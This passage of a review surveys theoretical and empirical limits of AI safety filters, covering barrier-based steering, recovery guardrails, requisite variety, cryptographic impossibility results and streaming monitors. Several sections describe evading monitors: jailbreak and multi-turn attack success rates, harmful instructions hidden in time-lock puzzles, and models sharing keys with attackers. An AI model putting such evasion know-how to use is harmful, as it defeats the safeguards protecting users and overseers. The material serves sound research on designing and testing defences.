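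Singh and colleagues prove that the margin never falls below the smaller of its starting value and h_c. They assume a smooth classifier, a first token that can always influence the score, and a controller that updates its corrections continuously and can make them any size. The margin must also start above ε and not be shrinking too fast. The model in the proof leaves out separate layers and the random choice of tokens.

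The filter was tested on a toy transformer with two tokens and one attention head, in which each token was a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with an ordinary barrier. No run crossed the threshold with either filter, but 1.3% of runs with the new filter fell below the minimum margin. The proof doesn't cover the simulation, which updated its corrections only at intervals. When an adversary disturbed the control signal by up to 0.10, 18% of runs with the new filter crossed the threshold, compared with 55% for the ordinary barrier. At 0.20, the figures were 65% and 78%. The new filter kept runs farther from the threshold but needed a much larger control signal, with a typical size of 24.2 instead of 0.43.

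### Classifiers as barriers in trained models

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes BarrierSteer, a method that gives up some rigour to work on trained language models. The researchers collect activations at layer 20 while a model writes safe and unsafe replies. They label every token of an unsafe reply as unsafe and train a small neural network to separate safe activations from unsafe ones. The network's output serves as the barrier h.

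During generation, let x(t) be the activation at token t. The model's own move is x(t) − x(t−1). If h(x(t)) is negative, the filter finds the closest alternative move u that satisfies

∇h(x(t))·u + αh(x(t)) ≥ 0,

where ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest, and replaces x(t) with x(t−1) + u. Several barriers, for example one for each type of harm, can be merged into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them. On Qwen2-1.5B, single barriers trained on one of 14 risk categories reduced the share of harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

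Tran and colleagues prove that, to a local approximation, an activation inside the learned safe set stays there and one outside moves back towards it, but the return can be slow. With α set to 0.01, as in the main experiments, the filter has to undo only 1% of a violation per token, so halving a violation could take about 69 tokens. In the short term, the filter mostly cancels changes that would make a violation worse.

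The experiments covered four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the figures before and after adding the filter. The researchers also used the nine standard attack methods to build the training data, but with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack was new to the filter and optimized its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Standard attacks succeeding (%) | Adaptive attack succeeding (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | MMLU (%) |
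|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 |

The filter stopped nearly all familiar attacks with little loss of general knowledge, and it added only 2.4 milliseconds for each corrected token. To check whether detection alone explained the gains, the researchers used the same classifier to trigger steering in a fixed direction, which stopped far fewer attacks. However, Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. It fell about as far with a tenth of the steering strength and with three other steering methods, so the strength of the correction may not be the cause.

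The adaptive attack is the better test of a guarantee, and it still succeeded about half the time on Gemma-2-9B, though the rate varied widely between training runs. A larger α stops more of these attacks but makes the model much less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 29.4% to 76.9% and MMLU accuracy fell to 37.8%.

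### Filters that recover instead of refusing

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an AI agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle at high speed. They propose a guardrail that replaces a blocked action with a safe one.

The guardrail judges actions by their consequences. Let ℓ(s) be the distance between the state of the world s and failure, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a situation is

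V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s)),

or the closest the agent will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid it. A negative value means that failure is already inevitable. The value of an action, Q, is defined in the same way for an agent that takes that action first and then does its best. The guardrail lets the agent act as it likes while Q is positive. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest Q.

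For example, a shopping agent might have a $50 budget and an $80 cart containing one $20 item, one $15 item and nine $5 items. It can remove two items before checkout. If it removes a $5 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $55, so Q is −5. If it removes the $20 item first, it can reach $45, so Q is 5. A filter that only checked whether each step reduced the total would allow either removal.

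Pandya and colleagues could not calculate Q exactly for language agents, so they used reinforcement learning in simulators to train a 1-billion-parameter model to estimate it. In the driving simulator, the model read a text description of the scene and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. When its fallback policy drove the whole way, 77.3% of runs reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. The figures were 85.2% and 13.2% for a version with direct access to the true positions, and 39.5% and 59.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of the general-purpose models they tested.

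The guardrail also supervised other driving agents, in a comparison with a monitor that stopped the run when it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. The monitor had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation before the crash, but no more cars reached the goal than with no guardrail. Adding a fallback policy to the monitor hardly helped, because by the time a crash was one action away, it was often too late to steer away. The guardrail trained on long-term consequences had the highest success rate with every agent.

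The shopping experiment was much smaller, with 8 starting situations. The guardrail kept the cart within budget in 7 of them, the same as GPT-4o, while the model it was trained from did so in 5. In a third experiment, the guardrail advised a simulated human driver, and the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so this experiment tested only whether the guardrail could phrase the advice persuasively.

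The learned value is an estimate, and in driving it was too optimistic. When an action would have led to failure even with the fallback policy in control, the monitor detected this only 56% of the time. The method also needs a definition of failure that stays fixed after training and a simulator that reports failures reliably. Developers don't have such a simulator for many tasks.

### What the guarantees depend on

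A proof about a learned barrier guarantees safety only as the barrier defines it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their guarantee concerns activations and not the resulting text. An independent test of another filter shows how much this can matter. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat a conversation as a changing state and train a barrier to keep it safe at every turn. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested this filter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against seven attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The filter reduced the attacks' average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%. One attack's rate fell from 86.7% to 7.5%, but another's fell only from 98.3% to 87.4%.

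A known bound on the classifier's error would close this gap. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth substitute differs from the true classifier by at most η everywhere, a filter that keeps a margin of ε on the substitute keeps a margin of at least ε − η on the original. For example, a margin of 0.1 with an error of at most 0.04 leaves at least 0.06. The same arithmetic would apply to the difference between a classifier and actual harm, but none of these filters has a bound on that difference.

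A safe correction must also exist. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the filter's optimization problem can become unsolvable when safety requirements conflict with the limits of the actuators. Suppose the filter in the harm-score example can reduce a rise by at most 1.5. The fifth step requires a correction of 1.75, so the score reaches 10, and at the sixth step it passes the limit. If the pushes continue indefinitely, intervening earlier only delays the failure. A chatbot's filter always has a safe option if it is allowed to end the reply, though doing so makes the chatbot less useful. An agent in the middle of a task may not be able to stop safely.

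Even a filter that works as intended can destabilize variables it does not monitor. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) simulate a system in which a filter keeps one variable from becoming negative. A second variable grows on its own, and it can be brought back only if the first becomes negative. The original controller stabilized both variables, but with the filter in place, the first stays within its limit while the second grows without bound. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses related failures, in which a filtered system settles in the wrong state or cycles forever.

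### How the cost differs from the waterbed effect

The limits on feedback also apply to safety filters. If an unpredictable disturbance between −1 and 1 changes the harm score after the filter has acted, neither the filter nor any other controller can cancel it. But to keep the score at or below 10, the filter only has to keep the planned score at or below 9, which leaves room for the disturbance. If the score also had a lower limit, the two limits would need to be at least 2 apart.

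The filter therefore rules out planned scores between 9 and 10, even for harmless text. Larger disturbances need wider margins, and no margin gives certainty if the disturbances have no upper limit. For example, if disturbances are Gaussian and independent from token to token, and the model always stays at the edge of its permitted range, a margin of three standard deviations leaves about a 74% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 tokens. A margin of five standard deviations reduces that chance to about 0.03%.

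Bode's theorem sets a minimum for the amplification caused by the waterbed effect, and this minimum applies to every controller that meets the theorem's conditions. No such minimum applies to a filter's margin. If harmless replies never score above 8, forbidding scores above 9 blocks none of them, and a more accurate classifier or a more predictable model allows a narrower margin. But if much useful text scores between 9 and 10, the same margin blocks that text, however little the filter amplifies disturbances.

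## The case that the binding limits are informational and computational

A safety filter can only be as precise as its monitor. If a harmful text and a harmless one get the same score, no controller can block one and pass the other, however fast or well tuned it is. Some researchers therefore look for hard limits in the monitor rather than in the feedback loop. A monitor can fail because its inputs lack the information needed to tell the two texts apart, or because extracting that information takes too much computation.

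### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, stated an informational limit in 1956. The variety of a set is the logarithm of its number of distinguishable states, which gives bits if the logarithm is to base 2. In the form given by *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, Ashby's law is

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the quantity the regulator is supposed to hold steady. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as insulation does in a house. Suppose there are eight kinds of disturbance (3 bits), two possible responses (1 bit) and no buffering. The regulator must use the same response for at least four disturbances, and those disturbances lead to at least four different outcomes (2 bits).

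Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply the law to AI agents. They conclude that an agent's actions and internal states must each have as much variety as its environment, because the agent can't respond to a difference it doesn't represent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that only effective variety counts. For example, a heater with a hundred settings still fails in a blizzard if its highest setting is too weak.

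The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. That is roughly true of a thermostat but often false of a filter, because refusing a thousand different harmful requests produces the same outcome each time, which is no harmful text. Counting disturbances therefore overstates what a safeguard needs. It is more useful to count the situations that require mutually exclusive responses.

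### Situations that need incompatible actions

*AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) develops this argument for agents. The "harness" is the software between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, the harness receives the proposal and some telemetry (readings from the system the agent is working on). It then allows, rewrites, delays or aborts the action. The environment adds a disturbance only after the harness has acted.

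Zhong and Zhu prove that a harness without memory can keep the system safe if and only if, for every combination of telemetry and proposal it can face, at least one intervention is safe in all the situations that the combination could indicate, whatever disturbance follows.

If no two of q situations share a safe intervention, the monitor must tell all q apart, which takes at least q different labels, or log₂ q bits. But checking situations in pairs does not show whether a larger group can share a label. Suppose the safe interventions are {1, 2} in one situation, {2, 3} in another and {1, 3} in a third. Any two of these sets overlap, but no intervention is in all three, so a monitor that gives the three situations the same label leaves the harness with no intervention that is safe in all of them.

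Real sensors make errors, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, covers that case. Assume that the q situations are equally likely, that their lists have nothing in common, and that the harness relies only on the current sensor reading. If it is to choose an unsafe intervention with probability at most ε, the reading must carry at least

log₂ q − h(ε) − ε log₂(q − 1)

bits about the situation. Here h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε), and ε is no worse than the error rate of blind guessing. Like the entropy bounds on feedback, this holds for any controller, linear or not.

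Suppose an agent proposes an urgent change to a record stored on four servers, only one of which holds the valid copy. The harness must send the change to that server, because writing to any other would corrupt the data and waiting would also do damage. To choose correctly every time, the harness needs 2 bits of information about which server holds the valid copy. If it may be wrong 10% of the time, it needs 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or about 1.37 bits. With only 1 bit, it must be wrong at least 19% of the time.

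Whether a harness reaches that minimum depends on what its 1 bit of information is about. A sensor that indicates the right server 81% of the time, and otherwise indicates one of the other three at random, provides 1 bit and lets the harness reach the 19% error rate. A sensor that reliably reports whether the right server is one of the first two also provides 1 bit, but the harness must then guess between two servers and is wrong half the time.

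Most systems have a fallback such as waiting or refusing. If the fallback is safe in every situation, the harness needs no information to stay safe, but it may never get anything done. Zhong and Zhu demonstrated this with a language model that proposed updates to a simulated system. They ran 450 episodes with each version of the harness and analysed the 428 in which the model's proposals stayed within the range their theory assumes. The full harness completed every task without a violation. When they removed the telemetry showing which backend was valid, there were still no violations, but the harness completed no tasks. When they instead removed its ability to check the effects of its actions, it completed 410 tasks but could not confirm any of them. The researchers built the obstructions into the tests, so the results illustrate the theorem but don't measure how often real agents meet such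 situations.

If a chatbot must both refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, "answer" and "refuse" become incompatible and q is 2. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, an error rate of 5% requires at least 0.71 bits of information per request.

A harness can get some of its information from the agent's proposal, since what an agent proposes depends on what it has done before. Zhong and Zhu give an example with two states and two possible histories. Agents with one history always propose an action safe only in the first state, and agents with the other always propose one safe only in the second. A model that tracks both state and history can certify the two matching combinations as safe indefinitely. A model that tracks only the state has to include both proposals in each state, so it can't certify anything, even though it has left out no proposal.

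### What the monitor is allowed to see

Ashby also distinguished regulators that sense only an error from those that sense its cause, and argued that only the second kind could in principle be perfect. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this idea on language models that judge the output of other language models. These judges have the same job as a monitor, although the tests covered accuracy and instruction following rather than safety.

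In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge given only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

The pattern held on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests whether judges can tell which claims their source supports. Without the source, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the source, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten, but price affected accuracy far less than access to the source did. A judge may not need much of the source, though. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it had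 found with the full source.

Kumar and colleagues found that feedback from a poorly informed judge made a model's texts worse. The model wrote texts that had to satisfy a list of constraints, then revised them using the judge's feedback. Before revision, the texts met 84% of the constraints. After feedback from a judge that had not been given the task, they met only 70%, and further rounds made them worse. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%. Few real monitors have as little information as that judge. But in an exploratory test, feedback did nearly as much damage when the judge was given the user's request without the constraints.

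Most of the quantitative predictions derived from cybernetics failed, so the theory was a poor guide to the size of these effects. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 32 of the 81 they tested met the threshold they had set. The experiments support the general claim that a better judge can't make up for missing information, but not the use of Ashby's law to calculate how badly a monitor will perform.

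### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognize

A monitor can have all the relevant information and still fail. An encrypted message, for example, contains its full meaning, but someone without the key can't extract it in any reasonable time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap between having information and being able to use it to prove that some filters cannot exist.

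Their main theorem concerns prompt filters that run significantly faster than the language model they protect. Developers may query the model as much as they like while training the filter, but in use the filter sees only the prompt. It must let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output and no such filter can tell them from the innocent ones.

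The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, and adding parallel processors doesn't speed up the solution. Roughly, an adversarial prompt disguises a harmful instruction as ordinary text by hiding it in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. If the puzzle takes 100 units of computation, a model with 200 units can recover the instruction, but a filter with 10 units can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

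So the theorem depends on the filter being weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would take about as much computation to run. Such a filter would also raise the question of who checks it, and if it were trustworthy, its owner could use it in place of the model.

Stronger versions of the theorem hold for models that cooperate with attackers. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, the filter fails even if it runs for much longer than the model, as long as it can't break the encryption. These versions need only the more basic assumptions that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption exist. Another theorem relates filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them to watermarks, the hidden statistical marks that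 identify AI-generated text. If a watermark can survive certain kinds of editing, so can a hidden instruction.

Ball and colleagues also acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize. Their theorem is about harm that is hard to recognize, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They show that for any model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter has more computation than the models.

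The weak point of the argument is its criterion of harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem on output filters and makes explicit that the proof constructs the new model and the new criterion together. A developer who starts with a fixed criterion, such as "no instructions for making nerve agents", therefore can't infer from the theorem that output filtering will fail. The theorem on prompt filters doesn't imply this either. An attacker may get a disguised request past the prompt filter, but an output filter can still catch the answer unless the model disguises the answer too.

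Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they argue that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have often led to real attacks in cryptography. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That history is a good reason not to rely on prompt filters alone, but it doesn't show that any language model in use can solve hidden puzzles of this kind, or how often an attacker would succeed.

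### Does harm level off above zero?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for such a limit in existing models in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. Safety training usually makes harmful replies less likely but not impossible, which leaves some probability of harm for a filter to remove. The researchers gave models harmlessly framed cybersecurity prompts and unsafe prompts from a public dataset, and varied how many times the filter could query the model per prompt.

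The simplest filter generated several replies and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. The table gives the percentage of returned replies that were harmful.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42 | 28 | 26 |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31 | 18 | 15 |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24 | 12 | 9 |

Two other filters did worse by one to four percentage points. One also used the length of the reply and signs of confidence, and the other used some of its queries to set a threshold for acceptable risk. A layered filter that checked for exploit patterns and had a model criticize the replies did not eliminate harm either. Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm falls at first and then levels off above zero.

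The data are stronger evidence that harm falls with more queries than that it reaches a floor. All the rates in the table were still declining between 16 and 64 queries. For the smallest model, the decline clearly slowed. Each fourfold increase in queries cut harm by about 18% on average up to 16 queries, and by 7% after that. For the largest model, the decline slowed only slightly, from 29% to 25%. An experiment with several hundred queries might show whether the rate settles at 8% or keeps falling.

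Even a true plateau could have a simple cause. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 90% of the time, a filter that recognized harm perfectly would fail only when every sample was harmful, which happens 18.5% of the time with 16 samples and 0.1% of the time with 64. If harm stays much higher than this, either the model almost never gives a safe reply to some prompts, or the filter's score is picking the wrong replies. More sampling helps with neither problem, but a better score might solve the second. Dutt and colleagues report that many of the surviving harmful replies had an educational framing that keywords missed. The harm labels also came from keyword rules rather than human raters, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

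The accompanying theory does not establish a floor on the harm rate. The researchers state that for any fixed number of queries q, there is a minimum harm rate above zero that no filter can beat. But a filter that always returns the same refusal causes no harm and needs no queries, so the statement makes sense only for filters that must return one of the model's own replies, as the simplest filter does. The minimum can also differ for each q, and nothing prevents it from approaching zero as q grows. In another of the paper's theorems, the minimum is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of queries, so it does approach zero as m grows.

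### No finite rulebook certifies every safe program

Other arguments are based on logic instead of cryptography and put no limit on the checker's time. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. The goal is to give the gatekeeper two finite rulebooks, one covering exactly the permitted programs and the other exactly the forbidden ones. Every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

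Suppose a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but if the program obeys the rule, there may be no proof that it does. For example, a program could search the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. More generally, a program can simulate any other program and perform the forbidden operation only if that program halts. A procedure that identified all safe programs, and no unsafe ones, could therefore identify every program that never halts, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

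Two other rules are even harder to check: that a program's output must not depend on a secret, and that the program must eventually answer every request. For these, no rulebook can cover exactly the permitted programs or exactly the forbidden ones. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a property of a program's visible behaviour only if some finite record of that behaviour settles it. Such a record can show that a program logs its plan before writing any file, but not that it never deletes a file.

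The safe programs that a rulebook fails to certify can be short. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Certifying this program would make it unsafe, so the rulebook contains no such certificate, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe. The program is longer than the rulebook's verifier by only a fixed number of bits.

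If programs may run for at most T steps, the question becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program for T steps and see what happens. But a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes do about as much work as running the program. This is because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Any gatekeeper that reaches a verdict well before step T is wrong about some program of this kind.

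These programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested them by running each for a limited number of steps. For the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. Every gatekeeper that used shortcuts failed every time against programs written to defeat it. Random instruction sequences are a poor stand-in for the code that AI agents write, so these rates probably don't apply to it.

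Secrecy was an exception to this pattern. Between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs failed the secrecy test, depending on their length, and running the test for longer did not help. Pérez-Acle traced the errors in the longest tests to programs that publish the same endless sequence whatever the secret is, but at a speed that depends on the secret. Whenever the test stops, such a program has published more of the sequence for one secret than for another, so it appears to leak.

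The theorem leaves gatekeepers considerable freedom, because they don't have to classify every program. They need only a checkable list that includes every program they must admit and none that they must refuse. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, admits programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. A runtime monitor avoids the problem by waiting until a program attempts the forbidden operation and then blocking it. The theorem therefore limits advance approval more than runtime safeguards, provided that the monitor can recognize the forbidden operation.

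### Vassilev's argument from incompleteness

Vassilev (2025), a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues more broadly in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies every set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through.

The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer can output the prompt x", and it assumes a checker that accepts only true statements. A search program could go through all harmful prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted such a statement, and then output that prompt. The search program needs only about 20 bits to store n = 1,000,000, and the rest of it has a fixed length. It would therefore be a program of fewer than n bits that outputs x, which contradicts the accepted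 statement. So for large n the checker can never accept a statement of this form, although many are true.

The conclusion about guardrails does not follow. The truths that the checker cannot prove are about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without any information about such programs. For example, a policy of blocking every prompt that contains a certain word is easy to enforce without error. Vassilev adds a version for models that accept prompts of limited length, but its unprovable statements are of the same kind.

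Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. Language is ambiguous, and attackers exploit this with role play, metaphor and professional framing. A request to explain how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. If all three send the same words, the text does not contain the information a filter needs to tell them apart, and Fano's inequality applies. Vassilev's practical advice is to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them, which is sensible even without the theorem. The proof concerns only the existence of such prompts and gives attackers no method for finding them.

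### Safeguards that read the model's internals

Ball and colleagues prove theorems about filters outside the model and conclude that safety needs access to the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly criticizes existing guard models, because an injected instruction takes over the model's attention before any output filter receives text, and a guard that reads only text cannot detect this.

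Access to the model's internals could remove the computational disadvantage that the theorem on prompt filters relies on. The model in that proof has to solve the puzzle before it can follow the hidden instruction. Once it has, the instruction is somewhere in its computation, and a probe that reads the activations might detect it without repeating the work. The theorem does not cover such a probe. The probe could still fail, because the model might represent the instruction in a form absent from the probe's training data.

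Reading the model's internals does not help with missing information, however. If the historian and the thief have had exactly the same conversation with the model, its activations contain nothing to tell them apart, and neither a larger probe nor more computation will change that. The safeguard would need information from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or a record of what the user has done before.

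## Whether runtime safeguards meet the theorems' conditions

Bode's theorem and its extensions restrict a safeguard only if it meets their conditions, and four of these are in doubt for language models. The safeguard must form a closed loop. Its correction must come at least one step after the error that prompted it. The correction must add to the disturbance instead of replacing it. Any harm that reappears must do so at a different frequency, meaning a different speed of change, because the theorem describes a trade-off between frequencies, not between topics or behaviours.

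The theorem's condition on frequencies concerns slow and fast errors in one measured quantity, such as a harm score. Both kinds can occur in a single reply about chemistry, so the theorem does not imply that a safeguard that suppresses harmful text about chemistry must lead to more of it about biology. The version for several quantities does allow amplification in one to offset suppression in another, but only among quantities that the loop measures and corrects.

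| Safeguard | Closed loop? | At least one step late? | Adds to the disturbance? | Are the regimes frequencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | No | No | No | No |
| Filter on the finished reply | No | No | No | No |
| Streaming monitor that ends the reply | No, it acts once | Yes, unless a buffer holds the text | No | No |
| Guard with rollback and rewriting | Yes | No, a buffer holds the text | No | Hardly, most passages get no correction |
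| Constant or precomputed steering | No | Not applicable | Roughly | Yes, but there is no loop |
| Steering that measures each layer | Yes | No, for the activation that the layer reads | Roughly | Yes, across layers |
| Steering that measures each token | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes, across tokens |
| Agent retry loop | Yes | No, for blocked actions | No | Hardly, a run allows few retries |

Only steering that measures activations at each token comes close to meeting all four conditions. Precomputed PID steering fails the first because, as Skifstad and colleagues objected, it never measures the activations that a user's prompt produces.

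Steering that measures each layer also avoids the limit in Bode's theorem, because it corrects the activation before the layer uses it. If the controller removes half of the error it measures, the error arriving at each layer still satisfies the theorem, but the error left after correction is half as large at every frequency. The average ln|S| for this remaining error is therefore ln 0.5, or −0.69, instead of zero. The remaining error is the one that matters because later computation uses only the corrected activation.

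Even for steering across tokens, the theorem is an approximation. In a stable linear loop, a constant push only moves the resting point, but in a language model it can also change how the model reacts to errors. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified loop in which the model receives the probability-weighted average of all possible next tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) instead of one randomly chosen token. This simplification let Jones write the loop's response to a small change as the product of the inverse of the sampling temperature, the covariance of the embeddings, and the network's own response. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the temperature and a steering vector determined whether the text settled into a repeating cycle or wandered chaotically.

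Ordinary chatbots are harder to analyse because they choose one token at a time and append it to the text. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) points out that this loop includes both the model and the rule for updating the text, and that an exact linear approximation is generally unavailable.

### Inspection before release

An output filter scores a reply before the user sees it, so the text it removes does no harm. A thermostat, by contrast, responds only after the room is already cold.

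Suppose a reply alternates between harmless and harmful passages, starting with a harmless one. A perfect filter that inspects each passage before release blocks every harmful one and releases every harmless one. If the filter instead runs one passage behind, blocking a passage when the previous one was harmful, it releases every harmful passage and blocks every harmless one except the first.

The determinant argument for finite replies gives the same result. In a strictly causal loop, the matrix L has zeros on its diagonal, so det S equals 1. Inspection before release puts non-zero entries on the diagonal. If the correction removes half of each step's error before release and does nothing else, S is half the identity matrix, and over ten steps its determinant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Every pattern of errors then shrinks. However, the user has to wait longer for the reply, and the filter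 can remove only the harm that its monitor detects.

### Blocking loses information

Blocking also violates the condition that a correction adds to the disturbance. A heater that warms a room by 2 degrees meets this condition, because subtracting 2 degrees gives the temperature the room would have had without it. A standard refusal doesn't, because it replaces the original reply without leaving a way to work out what that reply was. Defining the correction as the difference between the refusal and the original reply would make it additive, but the correction would then depend on the current reply, which a strictly causal controller has not yet measured.

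To see what the map from many replies to one refusal costs, suppose a model gives one of 1,024 equally likely replies, which carry 10 bits of information. A filter replaces 256 of them with the same refusal. The refusal now occurs a quarter of the time, and the output carries

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 bits.

The filter destroys 2 bits on average by blocking 256 replies, and it leaves the other 768 unchanged. Users lose something they should have had only if some of the blocked replies were harmless, in which case those refusals were wrongful. Either way, the filter does not amplify errors in the replies it lets through.

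A streaming monitor that stops a reply late has a similar effect. It can't undo the harmful text that the user has already read, but it replaces every possible continuation with empty text. This correction cannot overshoot, because empty text contains no harm.

Rewriting comes closer than blocking to moving harm around. Suppose the system replaces each flagged reply with a new draw until one passes the monitor. If 20% of the model's replies are harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them without false alarms, blocking alone lets a harmful reply through 2% of the time. With rewriting, harmful replies make up 2 of every 82 that pass, or 2.4%. Redrawing spreads the probability of the flagged replies over all the replies that pass, including harmful ones the monitor misses. This effect has nothing to do with signal frequency, and a monitor that caught every harmful reply would avoid it.

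### Streaming monitors and the cost of waiting

Safeguards resemble the loops in the theorems most closely in their delay. Users expect a chatbot's reply to appear as the model writes it. When the text appears immediately, a monitor can react only to words the user may already have read. Waiting for more text before deciding gives the monitor better evidence but lets more of any harmful text reach the user.

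The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* makes this choice explicit with its delay-k rule, which ends a reply once the monitor has labeled k tokens harmful. As k rose, precision (the share of stopped replies that were harmful) increased from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful replies that were stopped) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Since about 44% of the replies in the dataset were harmful, the lowest k tested would stop about 15% of harmless replies and miss 1% of harmful ones, while the highest would stop about 1.5% and miss 9%. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a reply to classify it.

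False alarms fall with k because isolated mistakes rarely add up to k. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, independently of one another. With k = 1, it would stop 87% of harmless 200-token replies, and with k = 5 only 5%. If it also flags half of the tokens in a harmful passage, the first flag comes after 2 tokens on average and the fifth after 10, so the larger k exposes the user to about eight more tokens of harmful text. The count also never goes down, so false flags in a long harmless reply eventually add up to k and stop it. Counting only recent flags would avoid this.

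A classifier's training matters as much as the amount of text it sees. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete replies stopped 37% of harmless replies when it ran on partial replies. A monitor of the same size trained on individual tokens stopped 2.3%, with nearly the same recall. Much of the error that seemed to come from acting early therefore came from using a classifier on a kind of text it had not seen in training.

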